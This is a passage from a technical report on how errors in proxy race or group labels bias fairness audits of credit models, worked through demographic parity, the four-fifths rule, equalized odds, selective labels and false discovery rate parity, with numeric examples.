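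The error also distorts comparisons between audits. Two lenders with the same true approval rates for each group can show gaps of 18.9 and 11.1 points only because their shares of applicants from M differ. A single lender whose share of applicants from M fell from 20% to 5% would appear to have cut its disparity by two fifths with no change in its true approval rates.

The effect would be large for a real method too. Black voters were 23% of the North Carolina file, and 73.9% of the people BIFSG labelled Black were Black. In a population that is 5% Black, the same error rates would lower that figure to about 33%.

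(The error rates would probably not stay the same, since BIFSG also uses addresses. In places where few Black people live, the address pulls the predicted probabilities toward other groups, so the method would tend to miss more Black residents and to mislabel fewer White ones.)

An auditor who takes a proxy validated in one population and applies it to another therefore needs the group sizes in the new population as well as the proxy's error rates. The exact relation that Zhu and colleagues derive between true and proxy rates likewise depends on the label error rates and the sizes of both the true and the proxy groups.

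### The four-fifths rule

Group size can also decide whether a lender or an employer passes the four-fifths rule, a test from US employment law. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 as part of their guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures. According to one of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), if a race, sex or ethnic group has a selection rate below four-fifths (80%) of the rate for the group with the highest rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. They will generally not treat a ratio above 80% that way.

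The four-fifths rule in the US employee selection guidelines is a rule of thumb with exceptions. A smaller difference in selection rates may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female applicants unusual.

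The guidelines may not last much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concluded that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, regardless of the employer's likely intent. Under the opinion, statistics can still be one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. In July, National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The rescission would not bind the other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review.

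Researchers use the 0.80 threshold outside its legal setting. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, applies it to standard classifiers on two public data sets. On Adult, a set of census records on income, the ratios are 0.078 for sex and 0.386 for race. On COMPAS, the ratio for race is 0.645.

Applied to the example lender, the rule gives a clear answer with true labels: 30/56 is 0.54, far below the threshold. With proxy labels, the ratio is 0.65 when M is 20% of applicants, which still fails. When M is 5%, it is 0.8002, which just passes. (The margin is thinner than one person. The expected number of approvals in proxy group M is 378.5, and with the total number of approvals fixed, 379 would pass and 378 would fail.)

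The ratio rises because label errors push on both of its parts. Members of N who carry the label M raise the numerator, and members of M who carry the label N lower the denominator. Write ρ for the true ratio, M's rate divided by N's. Dividing the two averages gives the observed ratio:

$$\tilde{\rho} = \frac{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\rho}{1-\beta\,(1-\rho)}$$

When M is a small minority, β is close to zero and the denominator has little effect. The observed ratio is then roughly α + (1 − α)ρ, which lies a fraction α of the way from the true ratio to one. In the 5% population, α is 0.56, so the errors move the ratio more than halfway to one. A true ratio of 0.645, as for race on COMPAS, would appear as 0.85 with labels of this quality.

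The formula also sets a minimum for the observed ratio. If the lender approved nobody from group M, ρ would be zero, but the observed ratio would still be α/(1 − β). *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* gives an example in which one group is a third of the population and a third of the labels in each group are wrong. The classifier selects everyone in the larger group and nobody in the smaller one, and the observed ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

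For the proxy used here, the floor is 0.57 when M is 5% of applicants and 0.87 when M is 1%. When M is below about 1.7% of applicants, the floor is above 0.80, so a lender that rejected every member of M would pass the test.

An auditor who knows α and β can adjust the threshold to allow for this. A true ratio of exactly 0.80 would appear as 0.85 in the 20% population and 0.91 in the 5% population, so the auditor can test against those values. The exception for statistically significant differences also helps. In the 5% population, the observed gap of 11.1 points is more than six standard errors from zero, so an auditor who also considered significance would have good reason to keep investigating.

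The ratio is needed as well as the difference in percentage points. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* points out that a ratio of at least 0.80 guarantees a difference of at most 20 points, but a small difference does not guarantee any minimum ratio. For example, a lender that approves 2% of one group and 1% of another has a difference of one point and a ratio of 0.5.

### What a small accuracy gap can hide

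The true accuracy gap in the example is only 2 points, which suggests that the model works about equally well for both groups. It does not. Accuracy combines wrong rejections with wrong approvals, and here the two differ in opposite directions:

| Share of all applicants in the group | Group M | Group N | True difference (M − N) | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected | 16% | 12% | +4 points | +2.9 points |
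| Wrongly approved | 6% | 8% | −2 points | −1.5 points |
| All wrong decisions | 22% | 20% | +2 points | +1.5 points |

Adding the two kinds of mistake together cancels half of the difference in wrong rejections. If the lender had wrongly approved 4% of group M instead of 6%, the whole difference would have cancelled, and both groups would have had an accuracy of 80%. But the two mistakes have very different consequences. A wrongly rejected applicant loses a loan they would have repaid, while a wrong approval costs the lender money and leaves a borrower in default. Among applicants who would repay, the model rejects 40% of group M and 20% of group N.

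This cancellation already occurs in the true groups, so the proxy does not cause it. Each row of the table is a share of everyone in the group, so label errors multiply every difference by the same factor, 0.728. The difference left after cancellation shrinks by that factor too, and the proportion that cancels is unchanged.

A small observed accuracy gap can therefore reflect cancellation, shrinkage or both. An auditor can detect cancellation in the proxy data by reporting wrong rejections and wrong approvals separately. The auditor cannot detect shrinkage this way, because its size depends on the group composition, which cannot be inferred from the proxy labels. For example, an observed gap of 1.5 points corresponds to a true gap of 2 points in the 20% population but 3.4 points in the 5% population.

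### Two separate independence conditions

Equal weights do not mean that the two criteria rest on the same assumption. For demographic parity, the proxy label must be independent of the decision within each true group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, \tilde{A}=j) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

For equal accuracy, it must be independent of whether the decision is correct:

$$P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a, \tilde{A}=j) = P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$$

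Either condition can hold without the other. Take 100 members of one true group and suppose that a method gives 20 of them the wrong label. The table shows three sets of 20 people that it might mislabel:

| | Approved, repays | Approved, defaults | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default | Approval rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 members | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 80% |
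| Mislabelled, case 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Mislabelled, case 2 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Mislabelled, case 3 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 50% | 80% |

In case 1, the method mislabels exactly the people whom the model gets wrong. The mislabeled people have the same approval rate as the whole group, so the condition for demographic parity holds, but the model's accuracy on the 80 correctly labeled people is 100% instead of 80%. A milder version could occur in practice if a lender's files were out of date for people who had recently moved. An old address could cause errors in both the race proxy and the credit model, and the model might wrongly approve some of these people and wrongly deny others.

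Case 2 reverses this: the method mislabels only people with approved loans, and the decisions about them are as accurate as those for the whole group. The condition for equal accuracy holds, but the approval rate among the 80 correctly labeled members drops to 37.5%. Proxies based on addresses risk this kind of error, and Chen and colleagues show that it can make the measured gap in approval rates larger than the true one.

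Wastvedt and colleagues give a formula for the bias in group rates, such as the approval rate and the error rate, when an auditor uses estimated group membership. For the approval rate, the bias depends on the average error in estimated membership among approved applicants and among rejected ones. For the error rate, it depends on the average error among applicants the model judges wrongly and among those it judges correctly. The two calculations divide the same applicants differently, so labelling errors that are harmless for one rate may still bias the other.

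In case 3 both conditions hold, and the observed forms of demographic parity and equal accuracy are exactly right. The labelling errors are still related to repayment, since 70% of the mislabelled people (14 of 20) repay or would repay, compared with 50% of the whole group. Comparing approval rates among repayers would require a further condition, which fails here because the model approves 71% of the mislabelled repayers (10 of 14) but 80% of all the group's repayers.

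## Equalized odds

Equalized odds has two conditioning events, Y = 1 for repayers and Y = 0 for defaulters, so there are two sets of mixing weights. If the independence condition holds, an auditor who compares proxy groups is testing this equality, for y = 1 and again for y = 0:

$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=M, Y=y)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=N, Y=y)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$$

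In the example population, 840 of the people labelled M repay, and 600 of them (71.4%) belong to group M. The other 1,060 default, and 900 of those (84.9%) belong to group M. Among people labelled N, group M makes up 4.2% of the repayers and 9.0% of the defaulters. The rates come out as follows, with gaps calculated before rounding:

| | Group M | Group N | True gap | Proxy group M | Proxy group N | Observed gap |
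|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 65.7% | 79.2% | 13.4 points |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 11.5% | 19.1% | 7.6 points |

For repayers, α is 240/840 and β is 200/4,760, which gives a shrinkage factor of 0.672. For defaulters, α is 160/1,060 and β is 300/3,340, which gives a factor of 0.759. The gap measured with the same labels is therefore about a third smaller than the true gap for repayers and about a quarter smaller for defaulters.

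### How base rates change the weights

The two sets of weights differ because the groups repay at different rates. If label errors within each true group are unrelated to the outcome, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a repayer labelled M belongs to group M:

$$\frac{P(A=M \mid \tilde{A}=M, Y=1)}{P(A=N \mid \tilde{A}=M, Y=1)} = \frac{P(A=M \mid \tilde{A}=M)}{P(A=N \mid \tilde{A}=M)} \times \frac{P(Y=1 \mid A=M)}{P(Y=1 \mid A=N)}$$

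The last ratio compares the groups' base rates, the share of each group that repays. These are 40% for M and 60% for N, so the odds of 15 to 4 in proxy group M as a whole fall to 10 to 4 among its repayers. For defaulters, the ratio compares default rates, 60% to 40%, and the odds rise to 22.5 to 4. The group with the lower base rate is therefore more diluted among repayers and less diluted among defaulters.

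As a result, two equal true gaps look unequal. In the table below, the true gap is 20 points in both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Group M is 20% of applicants, 60% of group N repays, and the label error rates stay the same throughout.

| Share of group M that repays | M's share of repayers labelled M | True positive gap appears as | False positive gap appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
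| 80% | 83% | 15.1 points | 12.4 points |
| 60% | 79% | 14.6 points | 14.6 points |
| 40% | 71% | 13.4 points | 15.2 points |
| 20% | 56% | 10.7 points | 15.3 points |
| 10% | 38% | 7.5 points | 15.3 points |

In the second row, the base rates are equal and cancel, so both gaps are multiplied by 0.728, the same factor as the demographic parity gap. In the last row, the gap among defaulters looks twice as large as the gap among repayers. The larger gap can also appear to be the smaller one. With the example's base rates, true gaps of 20 points among repayers and 18 among defaulters appear as 13.4 and 13.7.

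Base rates also change over time. If a recession cut the share of group M that repays from 40% to 20%, the observed gap in true positive rates would fall from 13.4 to 10.7 points, even though the model still approved 60% of M's repayers and 80% of N's.

(The smaller factor does not always belong to the repayers. If group M were 80% of applicants, with base rates still at 40% and 60%, the factor would be 0.56 among repayers and 0.38 among defaulters. Most of the trouble would then be in proxy group N, where members of M would make up 61% of the defaulters.)

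### Label errors that differ by outcome

For equalized odds, the independence condition requires only that Ŷ and Ã be independent given A and Y, so label errors can depend on the outcome. Suppose the proxy relies on addresses, and members of group M who repay are more likely to live in mixed neighbourhoods. The proxy might then label only 60% of M's repayers as M, but 85% of M's defaulters. The total is still 1,500 of the group's 2,000 people, or 75%, as before. If the proxy errs at random within each outcome, the averages above remain exact, but with new weights. The factor drops to 0.60 among repayers, giving an observed gap of 12.0 points, and rises to 0.81 among defaulters, giving a gap of 8.1 points.

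An auditor who knew only the overall error rates would still expect factors of 0.672 and 0.759. Dividing the observed gaps by these factors would give estimates of 17.9 and 10.6 points, but the true gaps are 20 and 10 points. The same labels also break the condition for demographic parity, because repayers are overrepresented among the mislabelled members of M, and the model approves 42% of those members compared with 30% of the whole group.

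The formula by which Lamy and colleagues turn α into α′, its value among repayers, comes from a lemma with a simple proof. Keep only the repayers in the blend of true groups that makes up proxy group M. Each part of the blend shrinks to the fraction of it that repays, and α′ is group N's part of what remains. The same step applied to proxy group N gives β′:

$$\beta' = \frac{\beta\,P(Y=1 \mid A=M)}{\beta\,P(Y=1 \mid A=M)+(1-\beta)\,P(Y=1 \mid A=N)}$$

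In the example, the overall values of 0.211 and 0.062 become 0.286 and 0.042. Replacing repayment rates with default rates gives 0.151 and 0.090 for the other condition of equalized odds. The denominator in each formula is the proxy group's repayment rate, which the auditor can observe, but the numerator depends on the repayment rate of a true group.

The lemma assumes that the blend describes outcomes as well as features, so that label errors are unrelated to repayment. With the address-based labels, α is still 0.211 and the lemma still gives 0.286, but the actual share of group N among repayers labelled M is 0.333. Lamy and colleagues point out that estimating α′ and β′ directly from people with Y = 1 is often much easier, and doing so also avoids this error.

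### Correcting a model with imperfect labels

In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed post-processing, a method for removing a gap that an auditor finds without retraining the model. It approves each person with a probability that depends on the model's decision and the person's group, so with two groups there are four probabilities. The method sets them to equalize the true and false positive rates between the groups while making as few wrong decisions as possible.

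Awasthi and colleagues study post-processing when the group labels used to choose the four probabilities contain errors. They assume that the finished model applies those probabilities using each person's true group. This assumption might hold for an employer who trains on unreliable data but can ask applicants their sex. They leave open the case of a card lender who never learns anyone's race and so cannot apply the probabilities by true group.

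Their guarantee needs the independence condition above and a limit on labelling errors. For each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates must each be below 100% and add up to no more than 100%, which rules out labels that are worse than chance. The corrected model's gap is then no larger than the original model's, for both repayers and defaulters. It is strictly smaller if the original gap was above zero and the mislabelling rates add up to less than 100%.

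The proof also shows that the remaining gap is at most (α + β) times the original gap, in this report's notation, with α and β measured within each outcome. Label errors cause an audit to miss exactly this much of the original gap. For the example lender, at most 6.6 of the 20 points would remain among repayers and at most 2.4 of the 10 points among defaulters.

Without independence, very few errors can do harm. Awasthi and colleagues give a counterexample with two groups of equal size, with Y = 1 for half of each. If Y = 1 means repaying a loan, the model approves 65% of the repayers in one group, 60% in the other, and no defaulters. The only label errors, 1.3% of all labels, are among rejected repayers from the first group, 15% of whom carry the other group's label.

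Moving rejected people out of the first group raises its apparent true positive rate to 68.6%, and the second group's falls to 57.0%. Post-processing closes this apparent gap of 11.6 points by withdrawing 17% of the first group's approvals. The first group's actual rate drops from 65% to 54%, while the second group's stays at 60%. The actual gap grows from 5 points to 6, and the second group now has the higher rate.

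Awasthi and colleagues also tested post-processing on a data set of 1,885 people's personality scores and drug use. They predicted each person's gender from neuroticism and agreeableness scores, with a 40% error rate, and predicted drug use from the other features. Over 200 runs, post-processing with predicted gender reduced the average gap for amphetamines from 8.5 to 7.6 points among users and from 10.6 to 6.5 among non-users. For cannabis, the gap hardly changed among users and rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points among non-users. Awasthi and colleagues attribute the rise to small samples, since it also occurred when post-processing used true gender.

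Correcting with labels this poor leaves much of the gap in place, but it also raises the error rate less. For amphetamines, the model's error rate was 31.7% before correction, 33.9% after correction with predicted gender and 35.2% after correction with true gender. Awasthi and colleagues usually found this order, though they proved it only for a special balanced case. The smaller increase is hardly an advantage of poor labels, because it comes mainly from correcting less of the gap.

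Randomly flipping labels in COMPAS and the Adult census data produced gaps much like those the theory predicts. Flipping labels only for people the model had misjudged, which breaks independence, made the gap on Adult grow sharply even at moderate error levels.

### Choosing a proxy for measurement

Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, turn from correction to measurement. They trained a random forest on the Adult data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, and measured the difference in its true positive rate between women and men. The true difference was 11.49 points. They then replaced recorded sex with the predictions of seven other models:

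| Model that predicts sex | Accuracy | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.46% | 12.43 points |
| Logistic regression, all features | 84.29% | 14.50 points |
| Support vector machine | 83.80% | 20.45 points |
| Logistic regression, four features | 83.43% | 14.54 points |
| Logistic regression, five features | 83.43% | 13.52 points |
| Neural network | 83.35% | 10.25 points |
| Logistic regression, three features | 82.68% | 12.00 points |

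The least accurate model gave the estimate closest to the true gap, and the third most accurate gave an estimate nearly twice the true gap. All seven accuracies lie within two percentage points, so the experiment shows only that accuracy is a poor way to choose between proxies of similar accuracy. Six of the seven estimates are too high. With two groups, shrinkage cannot make an estimate too high, so the independence condition must have failed. This is unsurprising, since the income model and the models of sex used many of the same features.

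Awasthi and colleagues prove that the gap in true positive rates can be 100 points when measured with the most accurate proxy possible, even if the true gap is zero. Suppose half of all applicants repay, the two groups are equally large among both repayers and defaulters, and a lender approves only applicants who own a car. Half the repayers in each group own one, so the true positive rates are equal. Among defaulters, everyone in the first group owns a car and nobody in the second does. If car ownership is the only information available, the most accurate proxy labels car owners as the first group and everyone else as the second, which is right 75% of the time. But every repayer labelled as the first group is then approved, and every repayer labelled as the second is rejected.

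A proxy's accuracy can mislead even when independence holds, because it merges the two groups' label error rates into a single number. The shrinkage factor for repayers, which Awasthi and colleagues call the distortion factor, depends on each group's rate separately.

For two groups with equally many repayers and a fixed total number of label errors, Awasthi and colleagues prove that the factor is largest when all the errors fall on one group. Suppose a proxy mislabels 20% of all repayers. If it mislabels 20% of each group, both proxy groups are 20% wrong and the factor is 0.60. If it mislabels 40% of one group and nobody from the other, one proxy group is pure, the other is 29% wrong, and the factor rises to 0.71. Their plots show the same pattern for groups of unequal size, where it is still best to put as many errors as possible on one group.

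When one group is small, it matters a lot which group's members the proxy mislabels. The example proxy mislabels 440 of the 5,600 repayers. If all 440 came from group N, the factor would be 0.65. If all 440 came from group M, it would be 0.92, even though the proxy would then miss 55% of M's repayers. For measuring the gap, it is better to leave a large share of the minority out of its proxy group than to include a small share of the majority. The drawback is a smaller sample, since only 360 repayers would be labeled M, compared with 840 under the example proxy.

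An auditor who can estimate the factor can divide the observed gap by it. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on video game data for 2,883 English and German footballers. One model used age and an overall rating to predict whether a player earned more than the median wage, and another predicted nationality from the player's name, with an error rate of 25%. Among players with the same wage and nationality, names should reveal little about age or skill, and a check showed only a small violation of independence.

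The true gap averaged 14 points, and the uncorrected estimate missed it by an average of 8.3 points over 100 runs. With 250 players whose wage and nationality were both known, the correction reduced the average error to 4.6 points. With 100 such players, the average error was 5.4 points after correction, compared with 8.4 points when the gap was measured on those 100 players alone. A small validated sample was therefore more useful for estimating the proxy's errors than for estimating the gap directly.

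On Adult, where independence clearly failed, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate of the three. Awasthi and colleagues therefore derived a second formula that does not assume independence but also requires the label error rates among repayers whom the model approves. To estimate these rates, they looked up the true sex of the people about whom the proxy was least certain, which took far fewer lookups than choosing people at random.

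### Follow-up work

Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the independence condition, because testing it requires data that include the true groups. In *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2022) replace it with a condition that an auditor can check, and bound the true gap instead of estimating it. Their condition is that the number of people wrongly placed in a proxy group must not exceed the number in any of that group's four combinations of decision and outcome. This requires a very good proxy. The proxy in the example is 91% accurate but fails the condition, because it wrongly labels 400 people as M and only 122 people labelled M are approved defaulters.

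Bharti and colleagues also show that equalizing rates between proxy groups minimizes the worst-case gap between the true groups if the proxy wrongly places as many people in one group as in the other. If the errors are uneven, minimizing that worst-case gap requires deliberately unequal rates between the proxy groups. Uneven errors thus complicate correcting a model without the independence assumption, although they help measurement when that assumption holds.

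A 2025 paper from the same research group, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, calls the earlier assumptions "stringent" and "unverifiable". It relies only on the proxy's error rates, but it replaces equalized odds with criteria that test whether predictions are unbiased and well calibrated within each group. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that when a proxy assigns each person the most probable group, a prediction can be independent of the assigned group and still depend on the true group.

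### When only approved applicants have outcomes

The calculations so far include outcomes for rejected applicants, which a real lender never sees. This problem, known as selective labels, would remain even if every group label were correct.

Dropping the rejected applicants does not help, because if the data contain only approved people, the true and false positive rates are 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows formally that the gap in equal opportunity among accepted people is always zero, whatever the true gap. Equal accuracy can still be partly checked, since the auditor can calculate how often approvals were right, but this leaves out every wrong rejection.

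A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions distort each group's true positive rate. In this report's terms, the observed rate is the true rate multiplied by

$$1-\frac{P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid A=a)\;\epsilon_a}{P(Y^{*}=1 \mid A=a)}$$

Here Y* is the outcome after the auditor has filled in missing values with predictions, and ε_a is the predicted share of repayers among group *a*'s rejected applicants minus the actual share. The distortion grows with the rejection rate, so the more often the lender rejects a group's applicants, the more that group's rate depends on predicted outcomes.

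In the example population, the lender rejects 1,400 members of group M, of whom 320 would have repaid. Suppose the auditor's model predicts only 120 repayers among them but gets the right total for group N. Group M then appears to contain 600 repayers instead of 800, and its true positive rate becomes 480/600, or 80%, the same as group N's. The 20-point gap disappears even though the group labels contain no errors. If the lender's and auditor's models both underestimate repayment in group M, which is likely when they learn from the same past loans, the audit will tend to miss rejected members who would have repaid.

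Proxy labels then add their own shrinkage. They may also be related to errors in the predicted outcomes, for instance if both depend on addresses. In that case, the mixing formula no longer applies to the filled-in data.

Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the prediction errors from accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones, giving more weight to types of applicants the lender usually rejects. This works only if the lender sometimes approves such applicants. A strict cut-off rules that out, so their algorithm encourages some exploratory approvals. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness of a system that knew every outcome, but it was also given everyone's true group.

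Bail decisions pose the same difficulty. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a model's accuracy may look too high if people denied bail would not have reoffended. Without further assumptions, the data can only narrow the model's true performance to a range.

The need for outcomes also limits routine monitoring. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that estimates group rates from predicted race and ethnicity. The system needs only entries from members' profiles to estimate the share of each group in senior jobs, but it also needs each person's correct classification to estimate false positive rates. The paper demonstrates this second feature with a hypothetical model.

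## False discovery and false omission rate parity

A lender can calculate its false discovery rate from only the loans it made, so it doesn't need outcomes for rejected applicants. Police can calculate a similar rate for the pedestrians they stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon, without knowing who else was carrying one. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites New York's stop-and-frisk programme, where the share of stops that turn up a weapon may differ by race. LinkedIn's audits sometimes compare predictive values between groups, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

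The false omission rate does require the outcomes of rejected applicants, which the example population again treats as known.

### The two observed criteria

For these criteria, C is the set of people the model approves or the set it rejects. If the independence condition holds, an auditor who compares false discovery rates between proxy groups is testing this equality:

$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=M, \hat{Y}=1)\,P(Y=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=N, \hat{Y}=1)\,P(Y=0 \mid \hat{Y}=1, A=a)$$

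For false omission rates, the equality is

$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=M, \hat{Y}=0)\,P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=0, A=a) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=N, \hat{Y}=0)\,P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=0, A=a)$$

In the example population, the lender approves 674 people labelled M, of whom 450 (66.8%) belong to group M. It rejects 1,226 people labelled M, of whom 1,050 (85.6%) belong to group M. Among people labelled N, group M makes up 3.4% of the approved and 9.5% of the rejected.

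| | Group M | Group N | True gap | Proxy group M | Proxy group N | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 20.0% | 14.3% | 5.7 points | 18.1% | 14.5% | 3.6 points |
| False omission rate | 22.9% | 27.3% | 4.4 points | 23.5% | 26.9% | 3.4 points |

The shrinkage factor is 0.634 for the false discovery rate and 0.762 for the false omission rate. The corresponding positive and negative predictive values have the same weights and shrinkage factors.

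Both gaps make the lender look more lenient toward group M. M's approved members default more often than N's, and fewer of M's rejected members would have repaid. Yet the lender also rejects 40% of M's repayers and only 20% of N's. Criteria based on decisions and criteria based on outcomes often conflict like this when groups repay at different rates. The dispute over the COMPAS recidivism score had the same form, as Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) recount in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. ProPublica found unequal false positive rates for Black and white defendants, and the company behind COMPAS replied that the score was calibrated by race, meaning that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

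### The model sets the weights

Bayes' rule gives the weights for approved applicants:

$$P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=j, \hat{Y}=1) = \frac{P(\tilde{A}=j \mid A=a, \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)\,P(A=a)}{\sum_k P(\tilde{A}=j \mid A=k, \hat{Y}=1)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=k)\,P(A=k)}$$

The middle factor in the numerator is group *a*'s approval rate. If label errors within each true group are unrelated to the decision, the odds that an approved applicant labelled M belongs to group M are

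$$\frac{P(A=M \mid \tilde{A}=M, \hat{Y}=1)}{P(A=N \mid \tilde{A}=M, \hat{Y}=1)} = \frac{P(A=M \mid \tilde{A}=M)}{P(A=N \mid \tilde{A}=M)} \times \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=M)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=N)}$$

The last term is the ratio of approval rates, which the four-fifths rule also tests. The odds are 15 to 4 in the whole proxy group, and the approval ratio of 30/56 lowers them to about 8 to 4 among its approved members. For rejected applicants, the term is instead the ratio of rejection rates, 70/44, which raises the odds to about 24 to 4.

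So the fewer members of M a lender approves, the more the proxy hides any gap in false discovery rates. Suppose the lender adopts a second model that approves half as many repayers and half as many defaulters from group M, and treats group N as before. This model approves 300 members of M, of whom 240 repay and 60 default. The false discovery rate in group M is still 20%, and the true gap is still 5.7 points.

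The proxy now labels 225 of those 300 people as M, along with the same 224 approved members of N. Group M's weight in that proxy group falls to 50.1%, the shrinkage factor falls to 0.48 and the observed gap falls to 2.8 points. An auditor comparing 3.6 points with 2.8 would call the second model fairer, although the proxy is unchanged and the second model differs only in turning away more members of M, including 70% of those who would repay.

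The table extends the calculation to other approval rates. In every row, 20% of M's approved members default and the true gap is 5.7 points.

| Share of group M approved | Share of M's repayers approved | M's share of approved people labelled M | Shrinkage factor | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90% | 75% | 0.70 | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 60% | 67% | 0.63 | 3.6 points |
| 15% | 30% | 50% | 0.48 | 2.8 points |
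| 7.5% | 15% | 33% | 0.33 | 1.9 points |
| 3% | 6% | 17% | 0.16 | 0.9 points |

If a lender approved nobody from group M, the false discovery rate for that group would be undefined. The audit would still report a rate for M, because the proxy labels some approved members of N as M. Both proxy groups would have a rate of 14.3%, so the lender would pass the parity test.

Comparing two models by their gaps measured with the proxy can also rank them wrongly. If 21% of the 300 approved members of M defaulted instead of 20%, the second model's true gap would be 6.7 points, larger than the first model's, but its observed gap would be 3.2, smaller than the first model's 3.6. Under the independence condition, demographic parity and equalized odds cannot produce this error when there are two groups.

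Approval rates give some warning. Under the second model, the approval rate in proxy group M drops from 35.5% to 23.6%, and an auditor can see this drop without knowing anyone's true group or outcome. False discovery rates from two models, or from one model at two cut-offs, are therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding approval rates.

The false omission rate would give a clearer warning if the lender could measure it. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, use an identity that links the two error rates. Within any group, let π be the share of people who repay, μ the share approved, *p* the positive predictive value and *q* the false omission rate. Then

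$$\pi = \mu\,p + (1-\mu)\,q$$

Group M has π = 0.40 and *p* = 0.80. Cutting μ from 0.30 to 0.15 raises *q* from 22.9% to 32.9%, because the lender now rejects repayers it would have approved before. Group M's false omission rate goes from 4.4 points below N's to 5.7 points above it. Measured with the proxy, it would go from 3.4 points below to 4.3 points above, with almost the same shrinkage factor as before.

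Fairness measurements on ranked lists depend on the model in the same way. LinkedIn's *listwise outcome test*, described in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, compares candidates in adjacent positions. For each ordered pair of racial groups, it averages how much more relevant the higher-placed candidate turned out to be than the one just below. A negative average means that the ranking tends to place members of the first group above more relevant members of the second. LinkedIn has no race labels for most candidates, so it weights each pair of candidates by the BISG probability that the upper one belongs to the first group times the probability that the lower one belongs to the second. Because the ranking determines which pairs enter the average and with what weight, a new ranking model changes the mixture of true groups behind each average even if nobody's BISG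 probabilities change.

(The same paper defines a "false positive rate" as the number of false positives divided by everyone in the group. For group M in the lending example, that is 120/2,000, or 6%, whereas the usual false positive rate is 10% and the false discovery rate is 20%. Its weights are those of demographic parity, since C is everyone.)

### Linear and linear-fractional metrics

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* calls a metric *linear* if its conditioning event does not depend on the classifier, and *linear-fractional* if it does. Demographic parity, equal accuracy and equalized odds compare linear metrics, while the false discovery and false omission rates are linear-fractional.

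The names describe what happens to a metric when the model changes. For one true group, let π be the share who repay, *t* the true positive rate and *u* the false positive rate. A new model can change *t* and *u*, but π is a fact about the group. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, write the common metrics in these terms, which gives

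$$\text{approval rate} = \pi t + (1-\pi)u \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = \pi t + (1-\pi)(1-u)$$

$$\text{false discovery rate} = \frac{(1-\pi)u}{\pi t + (1-\pi)u} \qquad\qquad \text{false omission rate} = \frac{\pi(1-t)}{\pi(1-t) + (1-\pi)(1-u)}$$

The approval rate and accuracy are weighted sums of *t* and *u*, with a constant added for accuracy. The false discovery and false omission rates are ratios of such sums, and their denominators also contain *t* and *u*. For group M, the false discovery rate is 0.06/0.30 = 20%.

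Combining two models that each satisfy false discovery rate parity can produce a rule that violates it, because the rate is a ratio. Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which of two models to use. The first approves 100 members of M and 900 members of N, and 10% of each default. The second approves 900 members of M and 100 of N, and 30% of each default. Each model satisfies parity exactly. Across the two lists of approvals, 280 of 1,000 members of M default and 120 of 1,000 members of N, so the combined rule has rates of 28% and 12%. With a linear metric, two models that each satisfy parity always combine into a rule that satisfies it too.

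In optimization terms, the set of models that satisfy false discovery rate parity is not convex, which makes it hard to search. An earlier training method by Agarwal and colleagues could not handle predictive parity because, as Celis and colleagues explain, it required a conditioning event that did not depend on the classifier. Celis and colleagues instead solve a series of simpler problems, each with fixed upper and lower limits on every group's rate. Fixing the limits helps because a requirement such as "a false discovery rate of at most 20%" can be rewritten without a ratio:

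$$\text{false positives} - 0.20 \times \text{approvals} \le 0$$

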